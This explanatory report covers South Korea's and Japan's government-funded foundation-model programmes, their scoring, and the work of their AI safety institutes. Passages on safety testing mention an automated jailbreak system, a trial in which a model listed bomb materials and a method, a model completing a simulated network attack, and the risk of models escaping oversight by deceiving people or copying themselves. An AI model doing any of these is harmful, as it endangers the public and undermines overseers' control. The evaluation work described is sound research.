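# National foundation models and AI safety institutes in South Korea and Japan

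## What it means for a government to evaluate an AI model

The South Korean and Japanese governments both fund AI models built by domestic companies. South Korea's science ministry runs the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a contest among Korean developers ("the Korean competition" from here on). Japan's economy ministry, METI, supports developers through GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge. Each country also has a government institute for AI safety, South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korean AISI) and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI).

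Officials and newspapers use the word "evaluation" for a reading exam, a check for harmful answers, a staged break-in on a computer network, and work on a checklist. A yes or no answer to whether the institutes test the models their governments pay for would therefore not settle much. An institute can do some of this work for years without examining a single domestic model.

| Body | Began | Responsible ministry | Host body |
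|---|---|---|---|
| Korean competition | June 2025 | Ministry of Science and ICT | None (ministry programme) |
| GENIAC | February 2024 | METI | None (ministry programme) |
| Korean AISI | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications |
| J-AISI | February 2024 | METI and the Digital Agency, which oversee the host | IPA, a state agency for information technology |

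In each country, one ministry backs both the programme and the institute. The tie is looser in Japan, where J-AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants, and where the Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy for the institute. This backing gives a ministry a reason to dislike a bad result, though it doesn't prove that anyone has softened a test. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reported that people in the Korean industry suspected the Korean AISI had long said little about its results because it would be awkward to expose a gap between the big foreign models and domestic ones, including those in the competition.

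### Why the two governments want models of their own

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which its developer or others then adapt to many uses. A chatbot, a translation service and a coding tool can all use the same model. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build and run without depending on foreign companies or governments.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its answers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed, and users can reach them only through services the companies authorize. A government institute can download an open-weight model without asking permission, and it can question a closed model through the public service as any customer would. To test either kind before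 release, it needs the developer's cooperation.

South Korea already depends heavily on foreign models. The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) reports figures from the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. Korea-based accounts published 1,845 models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese foundation models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2 percent in 2023. The word "services" in the headline is too broad, because the figures count only uploaded models and exclude Korean services that run on GPT or Claude over the internet. An industry official linked the rise to lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work.

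The governments fear that a foreign supplier might one day change the terms or cut them off. Yoo Choon-sik, a former Reuters correspondent, wrote in The Korea Herald in January 2026 that this fear had driven the Korean competition from the outset, and that officials had repeatedly warned of strategic as well as commercial dependence on American and Chinese developers. In Japan, the cloud company Sakura Internet, the model developer Preferred Networks and the state research institute NICT worried that a particular model might suddenly change or be withdrawn, and that foreign models might spread through Japanese society before anyone had properly checked their safety there, according to Mynavi News' *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026). The two companies sell domestic alternatives, so they have a commercial interest in raising the worry, but it has some basis. The Indian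 Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until an American review was over. Britain's AI minister said in October 2026 that his country's institute was testing the latest generation, and added, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

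Language is another reason. In *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, Japan's Digital Agency called it essential that the government's internal AI service use models that fit Japanese vocabulary, expressions and cultural values. A further reason is that METI wants a domestic business in generative AI. GENIAC (2026) describes matching events, including one in May 2025 where 18 developers supported by the programme met user companies and investors.

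South Korea and Japan have different goals for their national models. The Korean competition set out to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawmaker who helped design the Japanese ruling party's AI policy, said in January 2026 that Japan was not looking to compete head-on with GPT or Claude and wanted specialised local models alongside them (Kwaak, 2026, *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*). This difference probably matters for testing. The closer a model is to the frontier, the stronger the case for testing whether it could help with an attack. A small model for hospital paperwork is more likely to cause problems by giving harmful or false answers.

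### Three kinds of test

A capability benchmark measures how well a model performs tasks. Researchers at Seoul National University built one for Korean with 9,396 items (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). Its literature items are multiple-choice questions about a literary context. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 98.76 percent of these correctly, and the best Korean model, from the telecoms company KT, answered 86.65 percent correctly. Foreign models had the top score in all seven areas, with a lead of 23.6 percentage points in common-sense reasoning.

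That counts against the argument from language, at least in the form "foreign models cannot handle Korean". But the researchers tested SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 and LG's EXAONE 4.0, not the newer models that the two companies entered in the second round of the Korean competition, so the results don't show how good those entries are. The test also doesn't measure safety, since a model could answer every item correctly and still tell a user how to make a bomb.

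A safety evaluation tests whether a model produces harmful output or a user can make it do so. NICT's WISDOM-AR system automatically writes prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards and then grades the replies, across more than 30 fields such as weapons and fraud. Tin Tức's *Nhật Bản thử nghiệm giới hạn an toàn của AI tạo sinh* describes one trial in which the system asked a model how to build a bomb. The model listed materials and a method, and the system graded the reply as harmful.

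If a developer trains its model on a fixed question set, the model scores well without being any safer in use. Fixed sets also go out of date as people find new ways to misuse models. For both reasons, NICT generates new prompts. It also matters who does the grading. Kakao, the Korean internet company, published safety scores for its small Kanana-2 models on AssurAI, a Korean-language set of 9,560 items in 35 risk categories, with another AI model judging the answers. 정, in *카카오 경량 언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다*, gives the smaller model's overall score as 0.70, against 0.68 for a Gemma model of similar size and 0.58 for a Qwen one. Kakao helped to build the benchmark and ran the test on its own platform, so a lead of 0.02 over Gemma is weak evidence for ranking its model higher. Satoshi Sekine, a deputy executive director of J-AISI, wrote in *JAI-Trust 日本の生成AIの安全性とセキュリティーのベンチマーク構築プロジェクト* (関根,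 2026) that it is difficult or insincere for developers to evaluate their own models.

Outside evaluators also need to test models in the local language, which a foreign laboratory may not do. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* (김, 2026), Kim Myung-joo, the director of the Korean AISI, says that the same model can get different safety results in English and in Korean. A safety score from abroad is therefore incomplete evidence for Korean users.

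A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The British institute had an OpenAI model attack a simulated corporate network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take a security expert about 20 hours, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026).

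A refusal counts differently in the bomb question and the network attack. A model that refuses to explain the bomb has passed that item. The network attack tests for dangerous capability, so testers need to know what the model can do when it tries, and they learn very little from a refusal. A user who finds a way around the refusal can still use the capability, and if the weights are open, the user can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

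Both institutes have an interest in this third kind of test. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* says that risks which may need to be managed nationally include models that could help people develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without consent. On 30 October 2026, J-AISI published an evaluation of how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes attack code. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model is more than twice as capable at this as its predecessor. Such tests are expensive, and Kim pointed out that long tasks and the need to run them repeatedly drive up the computing bill.

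### Six kinds of work

How an institute spends its time is separate from which test it favours. The list below orders its activities roughly from those that need no particular model to those that need a developer's trust.

- Writing guides and standards. J-AISI publishes a guide to the perspectives from which a company should evaluate an AI system and another on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. It also takes part in drafting international standards. A guide can improve many companies' tests, but it yields no finding about any one model.
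- Building test tools for others. In September 2025 J-AISI released an evaluation tool with its source code and test data, so that companies could run the tests themselves, as J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) records. The Korean AISI builds datasets and tools too, and has asked its government for a sealed facility, cut off from outside networks, for Korean firms to share.
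- Running joint method tests with other institutes. The usual aim is to learn how to measure, and the models are the material. In June 2026 the Korean AISI and its Singaporean counterpart published detailed results on whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions, with the models' names replaced by letters. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first shared guidance from the ten-member network of such institutes a month later.
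- Testing released models without publishing the results. The Korean AISI examined 42 domestic and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. Its public list names the models and the test items and, as 이 noted, contains no scores.
- Publishing results for named models. By August 2026 the Korean AISI had done this for one, Kakao's Kanana. The science ministry told Money Today at the time that Japan had no such case; the GLM-5.3 evaluation has since overtaken that statement, though with a Chinese model.
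- Testing before release. Here the developer gives an outside body access while it can still change the model or hold it back. As of 6 August 2026 the Korean AISI had never done so, and South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for it.

Announcements blur what counts as testing a model before release. 심 reported in *카카오, 인공지능안전연구소와 AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축* that Kakao and the Korean AISI signed an agreement on 28 September 2026 setting out plans for the institute to test language models before and after deployment, and for the two to negotiate how much they publish. In November Kim listed among the institute's achievements that it had taken part in assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. But an assessment before an organisation adopts a service may involve a model that has been public for months, so it is not necessarily a pre-release evaluation of the model.

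J-AISI was less far along in March 2026, when it listed a third-party evaluation environment, and its use in studying the abuse of frontier models, as future directions. The GLM-5.3 results appeared seven months later. The model's open weights made that evaluation easier because J-AISI did not need Z.ai's permission.

### Whether a result changes anything

A government evaluation might decide whether a developer keeps its state support or whether a model may go on sale, or it might only inform people who are free to ignore it. Even a rigorous, public test can therefore have no effect on the model. Kim said his institute supplies evidence but does not permit or stop releases. Companies and the government decide whether to launch a model or restrict a dangerous function.

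Funding is the other lever, and in principle a strong one, because a government can attach conditions to its own money without passing a law. Kim told 김 that the institute had carried out safety evaluation for the Korean competition. However, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) reports that the second round divided its 100 points among benchmarks (40), experts (35) and users (25). Safety was not a separate category, although the experts may have considered it in their scores.

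## South Korea's competition to build a national foundation model

The competition, which Korean newspapers call Dokpamo for short, is an elimination contest. The science ministry picks teams, pays for much of what they need to train a model, tests the models roughly every six months and drops the weakest teams. The ministry said at a briefing in August 2026 that it had originally planned to finish with two teams and spend a year from the start of 2027 bringing their models up to a global standard (Money Today, 2026).

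Fifteen consortia applied, and on 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver; Upstage, a startup; SK Telecom, a mobile operator; NC AI, which grew out of a games company; and LG AI Research, the AI arm of the LG Group. The ten unsuccessful applicants included Kakao, KT, the science university KAIST and a startup called Motif Technologies. Digital Today's *govt launches repechage for sovereign ai foundation model project after first review* reports that some in the industry thought Kakao's partnership with OpenAI conflicted with the competition's goal of independence.

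For this first selection, the ministry judged teams on their technical ability and experience, the quality of their goals, their strategy and technology, and their expected impact, according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper's list of criteria does not include safety. The ministry gave high marks to teams that promised to let other companies use their models commercially.

All five teams asked for data. The ministry budgeted 10 billion won to buy training data for them jointly and 20 billion won for broadcast video, and it promised each team another 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help with hiring, so the government agreed to cover the salaries and research costs of the people Upstage recruited abroad. Upstage, NC AI and LG also got graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for training. The offer for 2025 was 512 Nvidia B200s or 1,024 of the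 older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none that year because the ministry had picked them to lease GPUs to the project for their competitors to use.

The chip support has grown since. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026), an article in the newspaper Edaily, reports the ministry's figures as about 500 B200s in the second half of 2025, 768 in the first half of 2026 and a planned 1,000 or so in the second half. That last step costs 40 billion won (about $30 million) for each remaining team.

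### Round one and the case against Naver

The five teams showed their models in December 2025, and the ministry announced the results on 15 January 2026. It scored each team out of 100, with up to 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from a panel of ten outside experts and 25 from users.

Thirteen well-known international tests counted for 20 of the benchmark points. A benchmark from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, counted for another ten. For the last ten, the ministry compared each team's model on five tests with a leading foreign model the team had set as its target. The experts read technical reports and training logs. The users were 49 people with professional experience of AI, including startup founders. They tried websites that ran on the models and judged how useful and cheap to run they were.

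LG scored highest with 90.2 points: 33.6 for benchmarks, 31.6 from the experts and all 25 available from the users. The average was 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry published the leading scores but withheld the others. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the ministry wanted to avoid harming the companies.

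The ministry dropped two teams instead of the planned one. NC AI, whose consortium included ETRI, the host of the Korean AISI, was eliminated because of its low scores. Naver Cloud scored high enough to stay, but was eliminated because the ministry decided that its model was not independent.

The ministry's notice defined an independent model as one that a Korean team develops itself "from model design to pre-training", rather than a foreign model the team has only adjusted. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, starting from fresh weights, which are usually random numbers. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source designs but required them to reset the weights and do the training themselves.

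Naver's model handled video and sound as well as text, which required encoders, components that convert a picture or recording into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver wrote in its technical report that it had taken the weights of its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and kept them frozen, so its own training never changed them. Ryu set out this reasoning at length in a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026).

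Naver's use of outside encoders is partly defensible. Ryu himself agreed that developers commonly use them. Naver said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was a small share of the model, but by then the evaluation was over and the ministry did not consider the explanation. The borrowed encoders also had no licence restrictions, so a foreign supplier could hardly have taken them back. If the competition is driven by fear that someone abroad will cut Korea off, relying on a component that Naver had already downloaded and could keep using was a mild form of dependence.

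The ministry answered that the competition is meant to show that a team can do the training. A team that copies a finished encoder has shown only that it can use one, and it might struggle to build the next version without a good open model. That seems a fair reading of the notice. But Ryu also said that the ministry would spell out its standards for later rounds and score teams by their degree of direct training, which suggests that the original all-or-nothing rule was too crude. Upstage and SK Telecom also drew complaints over how they credited other people's work, but the experts treated those as ethical lapses and let both teams through.

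Independence in this sense does not affect how safely a model behaves. The Naver decision is still relevant to safety because the ministry set a minimum condition, separate from the points, and enforced it against one of the country's largest technology companies. The ministry could set and enforce a minimum condition for safety in the same way.

### Motif's score in round two

Naver accepted the decision and declined to try again. Three teams remained for four places, so the ministry opened a new call to teams that had lost earlier and to any other capable applicants. It chose Motif, which had not been selected the previous August, and promised it the same total time and resources as the others.

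The second round divided the 100 points in the same way, but the ministry replaced the international tests with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The company Artificial Analysis compiles this index from tests in areas such as coding, scientific reasoning and carrying out tasks with software tools. The index counted for 25 points and the NIA benchmark for 15. Members of the public joined the AI professionals as judges.

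The ministry announced on 18 August 2026 that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG had advanced and Motif had been eliminated. Nine days later, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reported the scores below. A model's size is its number of parameters, which are mostly its weights.

| Team and model | Parameters (billions) | Artificial Analysis index (25) | NIA benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | AI professionals (15) | Public (10) | Total |
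|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 250 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 314 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Motif had by far the best result on the index, with Motif 3 scoring 47.4 out of 100. The index was worth 25 points, so the ministry divided this score by four to get 11.9. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives 11.75 because it starts from the rounded score of 47. The NIA benchmark added 12.7, for a benchmark score of 24.6 out of 40. The experts gave Motif 27.1 out of 35. Users gave it 14.1 out of 25, with 8.4 from AI professionals and 5.7 from the public. Its total was 65.8, which was 3.2 points short of third place.

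Dividing the index score by four cut Motif's lead over LG from 16.4 points to 4.1 in the competition. No model came near 100 on the index at the time, so most of the 25 points were out of reach for every team, whereas a popular website could earn a team most of the points from users.

User ratings, worth 25 points, decided the outcome. On the other 75 points, Motif came second with 51.7, just behind Upstage, and LG came last with 50.1. Users rated each model from 1 to 5. Based on the raw totals, the AI professionals gave Motif an average of 2.8, compared with 3.9 for SK Telecom. The 185 members of the public rated Motif about as low.

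Motif objected that people who know which company made a model may favour a famous name over a startup. The ministry had checked the panels for conflicts of interest and had chosen the public panel at random, within quotas for age and sex, but neither precaution deals with this problem. The professionals also used websites the teams had supplied, so a low rating might reflect a clumsy website as much as a weak model. The published scores can't separate the effects of the brand, the website and the model.

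The effect of the ministry's formula for converting the index into points depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the ministry had measured the teams against the world's best score, 63, Motif would still have finished last, by less than a point. If it had used another ordinary formula, giving the best of the four teams the full 25 points and scaling the others to match, Motif would have overtaken LG and advanced.

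The ministry defends its decision mainly on procedural grounds. It revises its goals every six months to keep up with the field, it consulted the four teams several times about the criteria, and none of them objected after it announced the final version. Motif had therefore accepted the rules, but it is less clear that the rules suited the competition's purpose. The ministry eliminated the team that had got closest to the world's best models. That is easier to defend if the aim was a model that Korean companies and citizens would want to use, rather than one close to the world's best. Ryu said that Motif had outstanding technology but had fallen behind on usability and practical application.

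The index is also an imperfect guide. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* notes that the index's total can change considerably when the mix of tests changes. Motif came last on the NIA benchmark, though all four teams were within 0.7 points of each other.

The ministry released the results in stages. On 18 August it gave only averages and gaps. It said that naming a winner after round one had raised that company's standing more than its score justified and risked branding the others as failures. After complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded project, it named the leader in each category on 20 August. It released the full table on 27 August, after Motif asked for it and the other teams agreed.

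### What safety was worth

Neither round scored safety as a separate category, but both included it in the NIA benchmark. The first-round benchmark was worth 10 points. It covered mathematics, knowledge and the understanding of long texts, and also tested reliability and safety "in collaboration with the AI Safety Institute", according to Digital Today's account of the ministry's results. The published results do not divide the points among these subjects, so safety's exact weight in that round is unknown, though it was less than 10 points.

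Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reported that the ministry's 20 August release listed seven areas in the NIA benchmark for round two, including safety. The breakdown a week later listed eight, with "safety" and "social safety" as separate entries. Neither account explains how these two entries differ or gives a weight for either.

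If the benchmark's eight areas had counted equally, safety and social safety would together have been worth 3.75 points out of 100. The areas probably did not count equally. Upstage had the highest raw total, 732.4 against SK Telecom's 728.7, but SK Telecom received slightly more of the benchmark's 15 points, which could not have happened if the ministry had simply scaled down the raw totals. The two safety areas could therefore have been worth more or less than 3.75 points, and the only certain upper limit is the benchmark's 15.

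In practice, safety had little effect on who stayed in the competition. Edaily's Kim noted that LG scored relatively high on safety, but LG finished only 0.1 points ahead of Motif on the whole benchmark.

The experts may also have rewarded safety. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that, according to the ministry, LG's model rated highly for reliability and risk management. But the experts gave points under three headings: strategy and technology (10), achievements and plans (10), and wider impact (15). They relied on documents the teams submitted and on question-and-answer sessions, so a team could earn credit for describing its safety work well, which is weaker evidence than a test of the model.

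It is unclear whether the Korean AISI took part in round two. Neither Money Today's account of the 20 August release nor Kim's account of the full scores mentions it. The institute's director has said it carried out safety evaluation for the competition, but that could refer only to round one.

Neither round's published rules set a minimum safety score. A model that scored very badly on safety would have lost a few points, which it could have made up with a better website. The models also did not have to pass the ministry's tests before public release. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 with open weights in July, a month before the results, so people who had downloaded it could have kept using it whatever the benchmark found. The headline results did not include the safety scores. The only domestic model with scores published by the Korean AISI was Kakao's, which was not in the competition.

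SK Telecom has supplied A.X K1, the predecessor of its round-two model, for defence applications. The ministry counted this in the company's favour as evidence that the model was practical.

### Chasing 95 percent

How close the teams are to the target of 95 percent of the leading models' performance depends on which models they are compared with. In January Ryu said that some teams, including LG, had reached 100 percent or more. He was comparing them with the foreign models that the teams had set as their own targets, and he added that they still trailed the very best models.

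By August, the Korean models could be compared with the leading models on the same index. Claude Opus scored highest at 63, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 62 and GPT-5.6 at 61, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Ninety-five percent of 63 is just under 60, although the newspaper put the bar at 57. Of the three teams that went through, Upstage reached 59 percent of the leading score, SK Telecom 56 percent and LG 49 percent. Motif, which did not go through, reached 75 percent.

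A percentage of an index score is a rough measure, since some points on a composite of tests may be harder to gain than others. The ministry also said that the gap had narrowed since round one, but it announced at the same briefing that it was considering a major restructuring because the leading models were advancing too fast. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) reported that the ministry doubted whether it made sense to keep spreading GPUs across several companies. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said the same month that the project's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

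In November, LG opened free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its round-two model, and said that performance across 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70 percent in eight weeks. LG reported that the score on AutomationBench, which measures how well a model automates office tasks with online software, rose from 16.9 to 74.6. It said the new version was on a par with two leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge*, 2026).

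The claim should be discounted somewhat because LG ran the tests itself and V4.1 Flash is a lightweight model, not DeepSeek's best. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) pointed out that K-EXAONE 2.5 trailed GLM-5.3 on three of the four task-based benchmarks that LG published, and that LG gave no scores for Korean. LG also had a strong incentive to publish benchmark gains before the next review, since the index had been its weak point in round two.

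### A second and much larger programme

The restructuring turned into a separate project. On 8 September 2026, The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reported that the science ministry planned to put 4.7 trillion won into a new homegrown model. For a few weeks it was unclear whether the competition would continue, and at the end of the month the ministry said only that it had not decided to end it. *독파모 계속 간다···정부, 4.7조 프론티어AI와 '투트랙'* (정, 2026) reported that the ministry confirmed at a briefing on 2 October that both would go ahead. The competition would spread Korean models through industry and research, and the new money would fund a model that could rival the best in the world.

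Seoul Shinmun's *3대 메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조…李정부 ‘성장 승부수’ 띄운다* (2026) reported that the government's draft budget set aside 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. By comparison, a team in the competition gets about 1,000 B200s, which are from an older generation.

Bae told the National Assembly in October that he had first considered giving the frontier project to the competition's two eventual winners. He changed his mind because giving so many GPUs to two companies would look like favouritism. The ministry now plans an open tender, and the state would invest for an ownership stake instead of the grant it had first planned. These details come from *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026). At the same hearing, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the whole project at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He worried that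 a company with that much capital would have a monopoly and that the government would pressure firms to contribute. Bae said he had not decided whether to set up a special-purpose company for the project.

Park also complained that nobody could show him how the government had reached the decision. Bae said on 6 October that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, and that some of the minutes were not in order (서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). By 23 October he was saying that some meetings had minutes and others did not, and that he had handed over all the official records.

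Critics have also asked why South Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, which would leave little reason to continue the competition. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University noted that the competition had also set out to build a frontier model, and wanted the ministry to explain the new model's purpose and timeline. He thought upgrading the existing models might be quicker than starting again. Both spoke to The Korea Times for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that American and Chinese AI had been advancing all along and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

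Bae replies that industry does not need an enormous model for every job, and that cost, speed and security also matter. This is right in general, and Choi made a similar point about lightweight models. But it is an odd defence of this competition, whose models have become very large. K-EXAONE 2.0 needs several high-end GPUs to run, which LG gave as its reason for offering the later version over the internet.

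Bae justified the frontier project partly on security grounds, saying that South Korea needed such a model to respond to cybersecurity threats. The ministry changed its view after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how fast the leading models were improving. A model that can find weaknesses in a network to defend it can usually help someone attack one, so if the project succeeds, South Korea will have a domestic model that clearly warrants a dangerous-capability evaluation. The Reuters summary of the ministry's plan in The Standard covers the tender, financing, chips and eligibility, but does not mention a safety evaluation. Taking an ownership stake would also give the government a direct financial interest in a model that its own institute might have to test.

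### The budget vote and the February review

In his budget speech on 2 November, President Lee Jae Myung repeated the 4.7 trillion won figure and called the country's own AI model "a national strategic asset", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December.

The National Assembly's vote on the 2027 budget mattered to the science ministry because the government's draft drew 8.3 trillion won of the ministry's money from a new fund for surplus tax revenue (이, *과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*). The main opposition party wanted to use the surplus to pay off government debt instead. The fund survived in the final deal, but the government may change the fund's spending by only 20 percent without asking parliament, rather than the 30 percent it had wanted (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes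 record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027*, 2026).

The ministry's final budget is 29.7 trillion won, slightly more than it asked for. That includes 9.4 trillion won for AI, of which 4.6 trillion is for GPUs, data and training or attracting skilled people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). That report does not name the frontier programme, and the ministry published only about two pages of outline after the vote, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환'확대*. The draft budget allocated 3.85 trillion won to computing, including the 10,000 GPUs, and 800 billion won to data for training domestic models, up from 30 billion in 2026. These total 4.65 trillion, close to the 4.6 trillion in the final budget, so the frontier money very probably survived more or less intact.

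The ministry had planned to choose the competition's two winners by the end of 2026 but has moved the decision to February 2027. It may choose the lead developer of the frontier project in the same month, and wants that work to begin in March. The frontier project's tender is supposed to be open to everyone, including single companies and consortia. Yet the ministry has also considered giving the competition's winners an incentive or priority, and 이 reported in November that they would get the first offer to take part. It is hard to see how the ministry can do this without facing the charge of favouritism that led it to separate the two projects.

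The three remaining teams have different goals for the last round. LG aims to have a frontier-quality model by January. SK Telecom wants to produce things that the rest of Korean industry can share, and Upstage plans to offer its model to ordinary users through the web portal Daum and add more Asian languages (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). Which team benefits will depend on the scoring, which the ministry had not yet fixed in August, when it said it would first consult the three teams. The ministry could still add a minimum safety standard at that point, but it would be negotiating the standard with the companies that had to meet it.

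## The Korean AI Safety Institute and the models it has tested

If the ministry did set a minimum safety standard for the competition, the Korean AISI would be the obvious candidate to test the models against it. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 and is based in Seongnam, a city just south of Seoul. It is a unit of ETRI, which the science ministry oversees, and its director is Kim Myung-joo.

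Korea AISI bases its testing on risks that it thinks the state has to manage. It took its two published examples, help with chemical or biological weapons and escape from human oversight, from international discussions. The ministry told Money Today that the institute also evaluates offensive cyber capability. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, described a visit to the institute, where staff test new Korean and foreign models for cyber risks, threats to national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or logging in to online services.

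Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* lists duties besides testing, including supporting government policy, drafting and reviewing international agreements, and looking for weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure. The institute also advises companies on certification and on complying with foreign rules, so it may test a model whose developer it has advised.

김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reported in September that the institute's evaluation office had seven staff, six of whom did technical testing and one of whom worked on law and norms. The figures came from material that the ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party. The testers run models themselves to check whether the models could help with hacking or give out dangerous biological information, and whether a user can get round the developer's safeguards.

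The institute's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won, a little under $7 million. The government plans to put more than 500 times as much, 4.7 trillion won, into its frontier model. Lee's figures do not include the institute's total headcount or its 2025 budget, so they don't show whether it has grown since it opened.

### Reports, tools and joint tests

The institute has done five of the six kinds of work described earlier. It writes reports, helps build test tools, takes part in joint tests, and tests released models without publishing the scores. It has published results for one named model. As of August 2026 it had not done the sixth kind, testing a model before release.

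In March 2026 the institute published an official Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey written jointly by researchers from many countries. According to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), in-house experts translated the report and added examples from Korean law and technology. The 2026 edition was already out by then, and the institute promised to translate that too.

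The institute also publishes a forecast report about every three months. For the fourth issue, in May 2026, its staff measured how words were connected in three months of news stories and reported that "governance" ranked first on all three of their measures. This may help outside experts follow the debate, but it doesn't measure how any model behaves.

The institute has also helped develop a tool for testing models. In June 2026, AIM Intelligence (2026), a company that sells AI safety products, announced XL-SafetyBench, a benchmark whose 17 co-authors included people from the Korean AISI, Microsoft and Seoul National University. It has 5,500 test cases written for ten countries, and the team ran it on 37 language models. One Korean case covers a kind of fraud that a translated American test would miss. It involves jeonse, a system in which a tenant pays a very large deposit instead of monthly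 rent.

The benchmark also tries to identify models that appear safe but haven't recognised the danger in a question. Such a model may refuse or dodge the question for some other reason, and a test that counts refusals would score it as safe, so this is sensible to measure. The company's description of the benchmark as a global safety standard is marketing, since no standards body has adopted it. The announcement also doesn't explain how much of the work the institute did.

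The institute has done joint tests both with the network and with Singapore alone. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists South Korea among the participants.

### The 42 models

The largest item in the record is the list of 42 models that the institute published in May 2026, covering the 16 months to the end of April. It is also the hardest to assess, because neither 이's article nor Money Today's gives the models' names or the number that were Korean.

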